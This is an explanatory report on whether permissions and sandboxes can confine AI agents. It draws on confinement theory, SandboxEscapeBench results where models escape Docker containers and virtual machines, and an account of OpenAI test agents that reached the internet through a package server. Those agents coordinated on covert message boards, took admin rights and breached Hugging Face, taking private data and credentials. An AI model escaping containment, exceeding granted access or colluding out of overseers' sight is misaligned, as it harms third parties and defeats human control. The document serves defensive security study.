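# Can permissions and sandboxes keep an AI agent from restricted data when its routes to that data are unknown?

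## What permissions and sandboxes do, and what an unknown route is

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a mail account until it finishes a task. Organisations that use agents give them credentials and a place to run code, then limit them with permissions and sandboxes. A permission is a rule that sets which identity may perform which action on which resource. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code inside it can reach. Both are meant to keep the agent away from restricted data, which is data that the agent, or the person it acts for, has no authority to read or pass on in the current task.

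Whoever sets such a boundary closes the routes they know about, but data can also travel through parts of a system that nobody designed to carry it. Computer scientists had described this problem by the early 1970s. Agents make this problem harder because they connect mail, files, code and outside services that a person would otherwise use one at a time, and because nobody knows in advance exactly which commands an agent will write.

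### What an agent can touch

A language model only produces text. A program around it, the runtime, turns some of that text into action. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe how this works in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and in similar programs. The runtime waits for an event, such as a message or a timer, then assembles a prompt from the new request, the conversation so far, notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions and descriptions of the available tools. If the model's answer contains a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. This repeats until the task is done or the agent reaches a limit on steps.

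Their running example is a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. Even this task uses most of what an agent can reach. The agent looks up the user's location in its memory, which such programs keep in ordinary text files. It calls a weather service over the network, perhaps with the user's key, and writes a file. A bigger task adds logins for mail and calendars, and documents retrieved from the web or a company's search index. All of this ends up as text in the same list of messages. Pirch and colleagues note that the intermediate messages may hold sensitive data even when the user sees only the final answer, and that this data can pass into the agent's permanent memory.

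Coding agents usually run with all the rights of the person who launched them, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has no file restrictions configured by default. Once a user approves a prompt or the agent runs a shell command, Claude Code can reach protected university data and authentication keys on that computer.

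A web page or code repository that the agent retrieves may also contain prompt injection, which is text that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. An outsider who can get the agent to read a document may therefore gain some influence over everything the agent can access.

### The layers, and what each one checks

Permission checks on tool calls are the control closest to the model. Before running a call, the runtime compares the tool's name and arguments with a list of rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code rule that denies a whole tool hides it from the model, while a narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks only matching calls, such as shell commands that delete files. The check covers only the request. NVIDIA points out that once an approved command has started another program, the application cannot observe or control that program,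 and that attackers often use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one.

Lists of forbidden commands can often be bypassed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, including one in which the developers of a tool named ShellSieve collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub and tried to bypass them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. An allowlist permits only the destinations or actions it names, so its author at least does not have to foresee every bad command.

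The operating system can enforce limits by checking each request that a running process makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, such as a request to open a file or write to it. Anthropic builds Claude Code's sandbox on such controls, and every process that a command starts inherits them, so starting a second program doesn't get around the limits. The built-in sandbox applies only to shell commands. The agent's own file tools, its hooks (scripts that run at set moments) and its MCP servers (helper programs that offer it further tools) run directly on the host machine. A user who wants those inside the boundary too has to put the whole agent in a sandbox.

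A container goes further and gives a program its own view of files, processes and network, but it shares the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let code out. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is separated from the host by a layer of software called a hypervisor, which is why NVIDIA recommends virtualisation for agents. Developers do not always follow such advice, partly because of start-up time, since an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give start-up times of about 300 milliseconds for a Docker container, about 100 for Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine, and 6 for their own process sandbox, which relies on the host's kernel. They state that Sandlock does not defend against kernel flaws or side channels.

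None of this limits where data may go once the agent has a network connection, so designers route its traffic through a proxy, a server that compares each destination with an allowlist. In Claude Code, Anthropic places the proxy outside the sandbox. Rules about hostnames can distinguish two services behind one address, which rules about addresses and ports cannot do, but only if the program gives the true hostname. By default, Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may reach hosts that are not on the allowlist. Finer rules can filter by the method and path of each web request, but for encrypted traffic they work only if the sandboxed program accepts a proxy that decrypts it.

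Data can leave through a legitimate site on the allowlist. Anyone can store material on github.com, for example, and Anthropic names that domain as a possible route out.

### Boundaries and instructions

All these layers act outside the model, but many deployments also rely on telling the agent what not to do. The files that set up an OpenClaw-style agent usually contain security guidance in plain English. Pirch and colleagues observe that such guidance is "mediated by the LLM only" (large language model), so later text can override it. Anthropic likewise says that in Claude Code, instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

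Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model as an operating system treats a user. A user may make mistakes or be tricked, so the kernel's protection does not depend on the user. The four agents they examined fall well short of this. In all four, every tool's output goes into one shared context, where nothing prevents a stranger's web page from influencing what happens to a confidential file.

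Instructions have a measurable effect on what an agent does. Rashidi reports an experiment in which researchers removed the sentence in a prompt that stated the authorised scope of a task, and the rate at which Claude Code took additional, unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A control that depends on one sentence in the prompt is hard to call a boundary. The experiment also exposes a weakness in permissions, since all the additional actions were within the agent's permissions. Permissions determine whether an agent may take an action at all, but not whether the task calls for that action now.

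Systems usually fill the gap by asking the user for approval. Slides from UT Austin separate two questions that every permission system has to answer, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" People who get approval requests all day tend to start clicking yes. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user, and Anthropic has made this the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions. This is an improvement on an instruction to the agent because the reviewer is separate from the agent's own model, but the reviewer's decisions are still a model's judgement rather than a fixed rule.

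### The confinement problem

The theory behind permissions and sandboxes is about fifty years old. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who runs someone else's program (the service) on private data can make sure that the service passes the data to nobody else. Lampson noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves no evidence.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three families:

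- Storage channels: the service writes something, such as a temporary file, where another program can read it.
- Legitimate channels: the service hides data in output it is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, a copy of which goes to the service's owner.
- Covert channels: the service uses something that nobody designed to carry information. It can work the machine harder or less hard, for example, while another program watches the machine slow down and speed up.

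The last of these may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding makes it reliable as long as there is some signal, however faint. A side channel is similar but has no deliberate sender; the system's behaviour, such as its response time, reveals the information.

These families of channels carry over easily to agents. A shared folder is a storage channel, a permitted search query is a legitimate channel, and the timing of requests can serve as a covert channel. Lampson's service had an owner waiting for the data, but an agent can leak data without such an accomplice, for example by putting restricted data into a public bug report while trying to be helpful.

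Lampson then looked for rules that would guarantee confinement. Forbidding the program to call any other program would work, but it is impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data and would have to be forbidden too. A weaker rule, transitivity, lets the confined program call other programs, provided that any untrusted ones are also confined. Many modern failures violate this rule through transitive access, meaning access through an intermediary. For example, an agent may be allowed to contact a service that can contact the internet. Lampson also required that a confined program be memoryless, meaning that it cannot keep information from one call to the next.

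The customer still has to trust the operating system, whose designers must find and block every channel. Lampson thought the number of channels "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that any rigorous method could identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert ones slows the system unreasonably. As a less demanding alternative, Lampson suggested limiting how much a covert channel can carry and accepting leaks within that limit.

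### Principles for a boundary, and a deputy with two masters

Saltzer and Schroeder offered designers eight principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Two have become standard terms. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system should check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. An agent that inherits all its user's rights violates least privilege, and a sandbox that covers shell commands but not the file tools does not provide complete mediation by itself.

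Least common mechanism, a less famous principle on their list, matters just as much here. The principle is that designers should minimise the machinery that several users share, because any shared mechanism could carry information from one user to another. Cloud services do the opposite by selling many customers the use of the same machines.

Least privilege has a subtler difficulty, which *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates with a nearly true story from a timesharing company. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file and the company lost its billing records.

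Hardy concluded that the compiler failed because it held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to express which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program that is led into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. An agent that reads a stranger's document while holding its user's mail password is in much the same position. Hardy also noted that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when someone else gave the compiler a new right. To notice this, the programmers would have had to re-examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

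### Noninterference

What would it mean for no route to exist at all? Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave an exact answer. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group can see. In their version, one takes a whole sequence of commands, deletes every command that came from the first group, and requires that the second group's outputs stay the same. Programmers often use an equivalent idea about inputs. For any two runs r₁ and r₂ of a system:

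> if public_inputs(r₁) = public_inputs(r₂), then public_outputs(r₁) = public_outputs(r₂)

The secret inputs may differ between the runs as much as one likes. Take a program of two lines, in which the salary is secret and the printed text is public:

```
if salary > 100000: print("band A")
else: print("band B")
```

The program has no public inputs, so runs with salaries of 90,000 and 120,000 should print the same text. They print different text, so the program fails the test even though it never prints a salary. Now suppose both lines print "done", but the first does a second of extra work beforehand. The program passes if the public output is only the text, but fails if an observer can also time it. Whether a system satisfies noninterference therefore depends on what outsiders are assumed to observe, and Goguen and Meseguer said that they did not try to describe information that users obtain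 outside the system they modelled. They also modelled deterministic machines, whereas a language model's output is usually partly random. Testing an agent therefore requires comparing the probabilities of outputs across runs, which is harder.

Plain noninterference is too strict for some cases. A company may want to release customer records after removing the names, but plain noninterference forbids this because the records still influence what outsiders see. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) develops a version for such cases, in which one party may affect another only through an approved intermediary. This is close to what a network proxy is supposed to achieve for an agent.

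### Three places where an unknown route can lie

An unknown route is a path by which data can reach or leave an agent that the people who set the boundary did not know about, though a supplier's manual may document it in full. According to the University of Vermont, the most common mistake is to assume that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts everything, even though its limits are described in the product's own documentation.

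Some unknown routes run through the helper programs, proxies and shared services that the agent can contact. Even the lookup that turns a hostname into an address can carry data out, so NVIDIA advises restricting such lookups to trusted servers. Administrators can in principle inspect most of this infrastructure, since they or their suppliers run it.

Other routes lie in the service that runs the model. At each step, the runtime sends the list of messages to the computers that run the model, which often belong to another company. Anthropic's documentation says that isolating the agent does not change what it sends there. A sandbox on a laptop does not affect what the provider stores or which mechanisms its customers share.

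The model itself can also be a route. Training may leave restricted data in its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. A model that retains such data is not memoryless, in Lampson's terms. It can output the data without opening a file or contacting a server, so no permission check takes place. Notes that an agent saves between sessions are kept in ordinary storage, but they cause a similar problem because a copy in the notes can outlast the permission that covered the original.

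### Why a permission list cannot settle the matter

Suppose an agent may read the project folder and send files to a document converter, but may not connect to the internet. If the converter fetches any web address it finds in a document, the agent can still reach the internet through it. This can happen even when every permission is correctly enforced, because the permissions restrict only the agent's actions, not the converter's.

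One could extend the list to cover the converter, and then whatever the converter can contact. Saltzer and Schroeder showed where this leads with the question of whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. One has to check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change the rules for X, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. (For systems in which rights can spread freely, no general procedure can answer the question in every case.)

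Even a complete list would cover only the objects that appear on it. Rushby proved that access control guarantees noninterference under certain conditions. The rules must match the intended flows of information. The result of an action, and anything it writes, must depend only on objects that the acting party may read, and the action must change only objects that this party may alter. Reading the rules cannot confirm that the system behaves this way. Rushby's example is a classic military model of access control that governs flows through the objects it recognises but not flows through its own mechanisms, such as the table of permissions. Under noninterference, if a file is secret from a user, that user must get the same reply whether or not the file exists. A system that answers "access denied" for a secret file and "not found" for a missing one reveals that the secret file exists, even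 though it has enforced the permission correctly.

Permissions on a document also don't control what an agent derives from it after legitimately reading it, such as a summary, a search query or a line of code. Controlling those requires labels that travel with the data, an approach known as information-flow control.

Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement. It is hard to prove that a system meets such a requirement, because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. They also warned that unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use does not usually include attempts to take them.

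## Measuring escape from containers: SandboxEscapeBench

Companies that run models at very large scale usually isolate agents' code with small virtual machines or something similar. Much open-source agent software, and much of what developers run on their own computers, relies instead on ordinary Docker containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how often an agent can get out of a Docker container that has a security flaw. The researchers are from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and they published the paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

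### A sandbox inside a sandbox

An agent that escapes its container during the test must still be confined, so Marchand and colleagues run each container inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine acts as the container's host, and its disk holds a text file called the flag. An agent that reads the flag has left the container but is still inside the virtual machine.

The agent gets a shell in the container, with administrator rights in most tasks, and a network connection to the virtual machine and the internet. It has no search tool. From its prompt, the agent learns that it is in a container and that its job, described as authorised security research, is to retrieve the flag, but not which weakness the container has. A run succeeds only if the agent submits the exact text of the flag.

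Each of the 18 tasks has a planted weakness with a known exploit. Four concern the orchestration software, Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. In one, an account has more rights than it needs. Eight concern the runtime, which starts containers and sets their privileges. A typical mistake is to give a container access to the Docker service, which can start new containers with any privileges. The remaining six concern the kernel, and most use an old version with a publicly documented flaw.

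A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, from under ten minutes for the easiest to one or two hours for the hardest. Two more experts rated them independently and mostly agreed to within one level.

### Results by difficulty

Each model made five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in every completed run at levels 1 and 2, which consist of common misconfigurations. At level 3, where an agent needs to know a specific flaw or carry out several steps, each succeeded in 40% of runs. The paper's text reports no successes at levels 4 and 5, but its full results show Opus 4.5 solving one level-5 task in two of five runs, a discrepancy the paper does not explain. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall success rate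 of 18%, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had one of 16%.

The paper also gives two overall figures for Opus 4.5, 0.49 and 56%, with no explanation of how they relate. Both can be reconstructed from the full results, in which Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 of 90 planned runs (0.49) and solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once (56%). A third figure, 0.52, excludes six runs, apparently because technical errors interrupted them. The success rate per run better indicates what a single attempt can achieve. The table below uses that rate and excludes the missing runs, so some of its figures differ slightly from those in the paper's text.

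| Difficulty | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (3 tasks) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Level 2 (3 tasks) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Level 3 (7 tasks) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Level 4 (2 tasks) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Level 5 (3 tasks) | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| All tasks | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Tokens per run | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 100 million | 100 million |

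The two columns on the right come from an update that the team added soon after releasing the benchmark. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than five months after it released Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks (100%) at least once, compared with 56% for Opus 4.5. The per-run figure rose from 0.52 to 0.84.

Part of that rise may come from the newer models' token budget, which was forty times as large. But other tests also show a jump. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Epoch AI finds less clear improvement in discovering new flaws than in writing exploits for known ones, the skill SandboxEscapeBench mostly rewards.

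Human estimates of difficulty were also an imperfect guide to how well the models did. Mythos Preview did far better at level 5 than at level 4, and GPT-5.5 solved nearly half its level-5 runs but none at level 4. Level 4 has only two tasks, both involving Kubernetes, so this may be an accident of task selection. Still, an administrator who ranks weaknesses by how hard they are for a human to exploit could get the order wrong for an agent.

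### Token budgets and hints

The average success rate rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. Many of the original runs cost around a dollar, so trying again is cheap.

The trend holds on average across many tasks, but not necessarily for each one. In some tasks, the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, as if success required a minimum amount of work. In others, the numbers varied widely, and several short attempts might do as well as a long one. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against treating a lack of successes at one budget as proof that an agent cannot exploit a weakness. An agent that failed to escape a container using 100,000 tokens may escape it using a million. Limits on tokens, retries and parallel agents are thus part of an organisation's isolation, even if it set them only to control costs.

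In a separate experiment, the team told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness the container had. Below 100,000 tokens, this hint sped up both models considerably, which suggests that much of their early effort normally goes into finding the weakness. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5, so keeping the weakness secret gave little protection against GPT-5 at those budgets. The team suspects that GPT-5 finds useful information about its environment while searching for the weakness, and that the hint cuts this search short.

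### Failed runs in which the container did not hold

The benchmark counts every run without a flag as a failure, even if the agent crashed its own sandbox while trying an exploit and could then do nothing more. In the 100-million-token runs, such crashes accounted for 15 of GPT-5.5's 32 failures and all 14 of Mythos Preview's. So Mythos Preview escaped in every one of those runs in which its sandbox didn't crash.

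Marchand and colleagues defend counting crashes as failures by the agent because, in a real deployment, a crash would attract attention and stop it. That makes sense for measuring successful theft, but it overstates how well the container held. Of 75 crashed runs among the newer models, 18 froze the entire virtual machine, usually after an attack on the kernel. In those runs the agent had affected the machine outside its container, even though it had not read the flag. Crashes also make the token results harder to interpret. Success on the harder tasks levelled off at high token budgets, and the team cannot tell how much of this reflects a limit on ability rather than crashes.

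Other failures had more to do with willingness. GPT-5.2 scored 0.27, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but it also refused in about 46% of its runs, often by asking for proof of authorisation. GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failures. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that a container would contain it, since a different prompt might persuade it to continue.

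### Four routes the designers had missed

While the team was developing the benchmark, models reached the flag by four routes that nobody had planned.

Two of them relied on login details for the virtual machine, not on weaknesses in the container. The team created its virtual machines with Vagrant, a tool whose standard machine images come with a well-known username, password and login key. The container had a network link to the virtual machine, so an agent that knew these details could log in from inside the container. One model guessed the password. Another used the key, which Vagrant's makers publish online, and its written reasoning showed that it remembered both the key and where to find it. Vagrant normally replaces this key when a machine starts, but the team's configuration had turned this off.

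The other two involved old kernels. The team planted each intended flaw by installing a kernel version that had it, but that version had other flaws too. In one task, a model ignored the intended flaw and used an easier one. In the other, Opus 4.5 checked the kernel's version and chose Dirty COW, a well-known flaw from 2016, even though a shared folder contained a ready-made program for exploiting the intended flaw.

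Security specialists built this system solely to study escapes, yet it contained these routes, which they didn't know about. None of the routes was obscure, since Vagrant's default login is documented and both kernel flaws had been public for years. The designers had concentrated on the weakness they meant to test, while the agents looked for any way to reach the flag. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the institute's announcement of the benchmark, mentions one of these routes as an example of "how easily gaps creep into container setups".

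The team found the routes by reading the transcripts of successful runs and checking whether the agent had used the planted weakness. It then disabled password logins, replaced the default keys, removed a feature from one kernel and took a privilege away from one container. This method can only reveal routes that an agent has already used successfully. It also depends on the flag, since the team knew which transcripts to read by whether the agent had retrieved it. A company may get no such signal when its agent reads a file it shouldn't.

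Marchand and colleagues cite a precedent from 2024. During a security exercise at OpenAI, the company's o1 model scanned the network, found a misconfigured Docker control interface on the machine hosting the test, and used it to read protected files.

### From a score to a chance of escape

For a given container and an agent that is trying to get out, the chance of escape is roughly a product:

> P(escape) = P(the container has a usable weakness) × P(the agent finds and uses it, if it is there)

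SandboxEscapeBench plants a weakness in every container, which sets the first factor to 1, so its success rate estimates the second. If Mythos Preview succeeds in 84% of runs against planted weaknesses and one container in a hundred has a comparable weakness, the chance of escape from a randomly chosen container is about 0.8%. The one-in-a-hundred figure is only an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. It depends on how carefully an organisation configures and updates its systems, and on how many flaws remain undiscovered.

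The test makes escape easier than it would be in a well-run deployment, because the agent is told to escape and nobody monitors it, so it has no need to hide. Other features make the measured escape rate too low. The agents were simple, without web search or long-term memory, and Marchand and colleagues expect better-equipped agents to do better. The test also excludes undiscovered flaws, attacks on the hypervisor, hardware side channels and attempts to persuade human operators. AISI keeps a further set of tasks private to guard against models having seen the public ones in training.

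The benchmark tests only the boundary between a container and its host. It does not test routes through permitted services. National Law Review's *AI Models Were Asked To Solve The Test* (2026) describes an incident involving such a route, in which a package server gave OpenAI's models access to the internet.

The current version of the paper advises developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. *Container Escape Benchmark*, by the security company Edera, quotes the paper as saying that correctly configured, up-to-date containers remain appropriate for current models, but that sentence does not appear in the current version. The Mythos Preview results make the stricter advice easier to defend.

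### Do virtual machines hold?

The usual remedy is a virtual machine, where an attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. MITRE, a US non-profit that publishes security reference material, considers containers weaker isolation than virtual machines because an operating system's kernel generally offers more to attack than a hypervisor. According to Marchand and colleagues, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats hypervisor isolation as a bare minimum and recommends containers inside the virtual machine as a further layer.

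Edera sells isolation of this kind and tested its product against the 18 scenarios, running 14 and assessing four from the design alone. By its count, the product blocked 16 attacks and reduced the danger of one. The remaining attack worked because the operator had deliberately given the workload access to the host's files, which a hypervisor does not prevent. In a test without that access, Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights, documentation of the product and several days to escape, but it failed. These are a vendor's tests of its own product, and Opus 4.6 is weaker than Mythos Preview, but the results fit the view that a separate kernel removes most of the escape routes in the benchmark.

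A stronger model got further against a more ordinary virtual machine. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how an engineer at the security firm asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a machine running on QEMU and KVM, two standard components of virtualisation on Linux. The engineer counts three escapes:

- The agent wrote an exploit for a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. It froze the host instead of working cleanly, so SandboxEscapeBench would have scored this as a failure.
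- After the engineer updated the kernel, the agent combined two bugs in a networking library. The library's developers had fixed at least one of them, but the engineer's Linux distribution still shipped a vulnerable version.
- After the engineer rebuilt QEMU and the library from the latest source code, the agent worked for about twelve hours and chained together four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

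The last of these goes beyond SandboxEscapeBench, where every weakness is known in advance. It also changes the first factor in the product above, because a fully updated system may still have a weakness that a sufficiently capable agent can discover. The set-up favoured the agent in one respect, because the engineer started it on the host and gave it a login to the virtual machine, so it could see which software the host was running. An agent that started inside the virtual machine would have had to work this out. The security writer Bruce Schneier nonetheless agreed that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough, in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026).

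The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker, although it froze the host. The engineer thinks it might have escaped with more time. Trail of Bits recommends minimal designs like Firecracker's, along with fast updates, few privileges, active monitoring, limits on running time and a fresh environment for each job.

The NCSC issued interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, and calls for several layers of isolation and regular configuration checks. Its scale for isolating computing resources runs from no separation to dedicated hardware. For especially risky work, it recommends a disconnected environment with all tools and information loaded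 beforehand.

SandboxEscapeBench is safe to run only if the model being tested can't escape the benchmark's outer virtual machine. People who run it on their own computers can use QEMU and KVM for that layer, but GPT-5.6-Cyber has escaped that combination. Testing a model of similar ability therefore calls for a stronger outer layer or a separate machine that has nothing valuable on it and no access to anything valuable.

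## The package server that led to the internet: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct access to the internet but let them contact an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could contact the internet. In an August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced how agents had used the server over about three months, at first to leave each other notes and later to reach the internet.

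### Transitive access

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent receives software with a known flaw and must produce a working exploit. Each run had its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python. Agents that write code also need software packages, which normally come from public registries on the internet. To avoid connecting the containers to those registries, OpenAI ran its own instance of Artifactory, JFrog's package server. Artifactory downloaded packages, kept copies and passed them on. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the server had internet access only for this purpose.

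This is a common and sensible design, and OpenAI had tested the sandbox before using it. In its first statement on the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) still called the environment "highly isolated". But the design created transitive access:

```
agent            may contact     package server
package server   may contact     internet
-----------------------------------------------
agent            may be able to reach the internet
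```

The last line includes "may" because the agent must also be able to make the server send requests of the agent's choosing and return the replies. An agent could not do this with a server that could only fetch named packages from a fixed list of registries, and OpenAI was relying on this limit. But Artifactory has many other functions, and flaws in some of them let agents send requests through it to other places. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. It is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, except that the authority the program misuses is a network connection instead of the right to write to a directory.

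This could happen even while the network rules worked exactly as written. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, OpenAI would have had to either trust Artifactory completely or confine it as tightly as it confined the agents.

Artifactory also connected the agents to each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given many workloads the same login and that the server does not keep its users' activity separate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote this review of the incident with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to the review, agents could see which packages others were downloading before any of them began to communicate on purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to minimise shared machinery was aimed at this kind of path.

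### From a stray file to a message board

The main dates in the table, in UTC, come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to Artifactory, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Artifactory relays an agent's request to an outside host |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
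| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the run continues |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory crashes, and staff open a security incident |
| 6 July, 01:16 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt Artifactory online |
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reaches an outside website again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI receives an alert and connects its agents to the break-in |

Much of the early activity came from tasks the agents had no permitted way to complete. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, which it could not open without the internet. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note: "Agent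 seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

Other agents found such notes and added their own, so Artifactory became a message board. The login that OpenAI had given them for downloading packages also let them write files, so they did not need to exploit a flaw to do this. When agents first got Artifactory to relay requests to the outside, on 26 May, they relied partly on information that others had posted there.

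A different service offered another way out. Some workloads had filtered web access through a cache, and on 26 May agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face with login tokens that users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity is connected to the July break-in. (In another case, OpenAI agents wrote to a German wiki despite a rule meant to limit them to reading.)

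### Warnings, a repair and 47 hours

Several people at OpenAI saw parts of this before July. In late May an internal team observed an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

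Agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that could run commands. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this incident did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. The people who had to close the route were therefore unaware of it, although others at the company knew about it by then.

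The people who had found the faults repaired them by removing the shared login from new workloads, blocking the functions that had given agents administrator access and restricting the types of request that agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect.

On the afternoon of 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. An agent later used the server to open a public bug-tracking page, about 47 hours after it came online. The earlier failures could reasonably have been mistaken for evidence that the route was closed. OpenAI had removed particular flaws from the server but left both connections that made it a route, so an agent needed only one more flaw to get through. Many remained, and Willison (2026) noted that JFrog's release notes for a later version listed eight vulnerabilities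 credited to OpenAI, though OpenAI's models found some of these during the company's own review afterwards.

Later that day, agents restored the message board by creating folders on Artifactory and using the folder names as messages. According to METR, this required only the permissions needed to install packages. Removing the shared login had closed one path to administrator rights, but agents could still communicate with each other.

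On 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. SandboxEscapeBench measures this kind of escape, but it did not by itself give the agents internet access. When the second agent tried to connect directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory, which an agent had already used to reach the internet the day before. A container benchmark score, high or low, would have provided little information about this route.

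### What the agents reached

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used Hugging Face accounts to upload specially built datasets. Processing these datasets made Hugging Face's servers return their own configuration, including passwords and keys, and later run commands the agents had written. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one worker process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

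Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew who was responsible, mentions "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. According to OpenAI's later, more detailed account, agents ran code on 41 dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's internal network and its messaging system. The private data they downloaded included a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file was from CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym, and it entered OpenAI's environment through Artifactory, so the relay carried restricted data inwards as well as requests outwards.

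One agent encrypted a private benchmark archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. Another agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, unencrypted as far as OpenAI's account shows. Revoking an agent's access does not remove such copies.

Agents also gained access to OpenAI's own secrets. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory readable by anyone on the network. They used these to regain administrator access, then obtained credentials for other systems. That day agents read 956 entries in the service that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. Lampson wanted a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI could end an agent's run, but anything the agent had saved on a shared server remained available to later agents.

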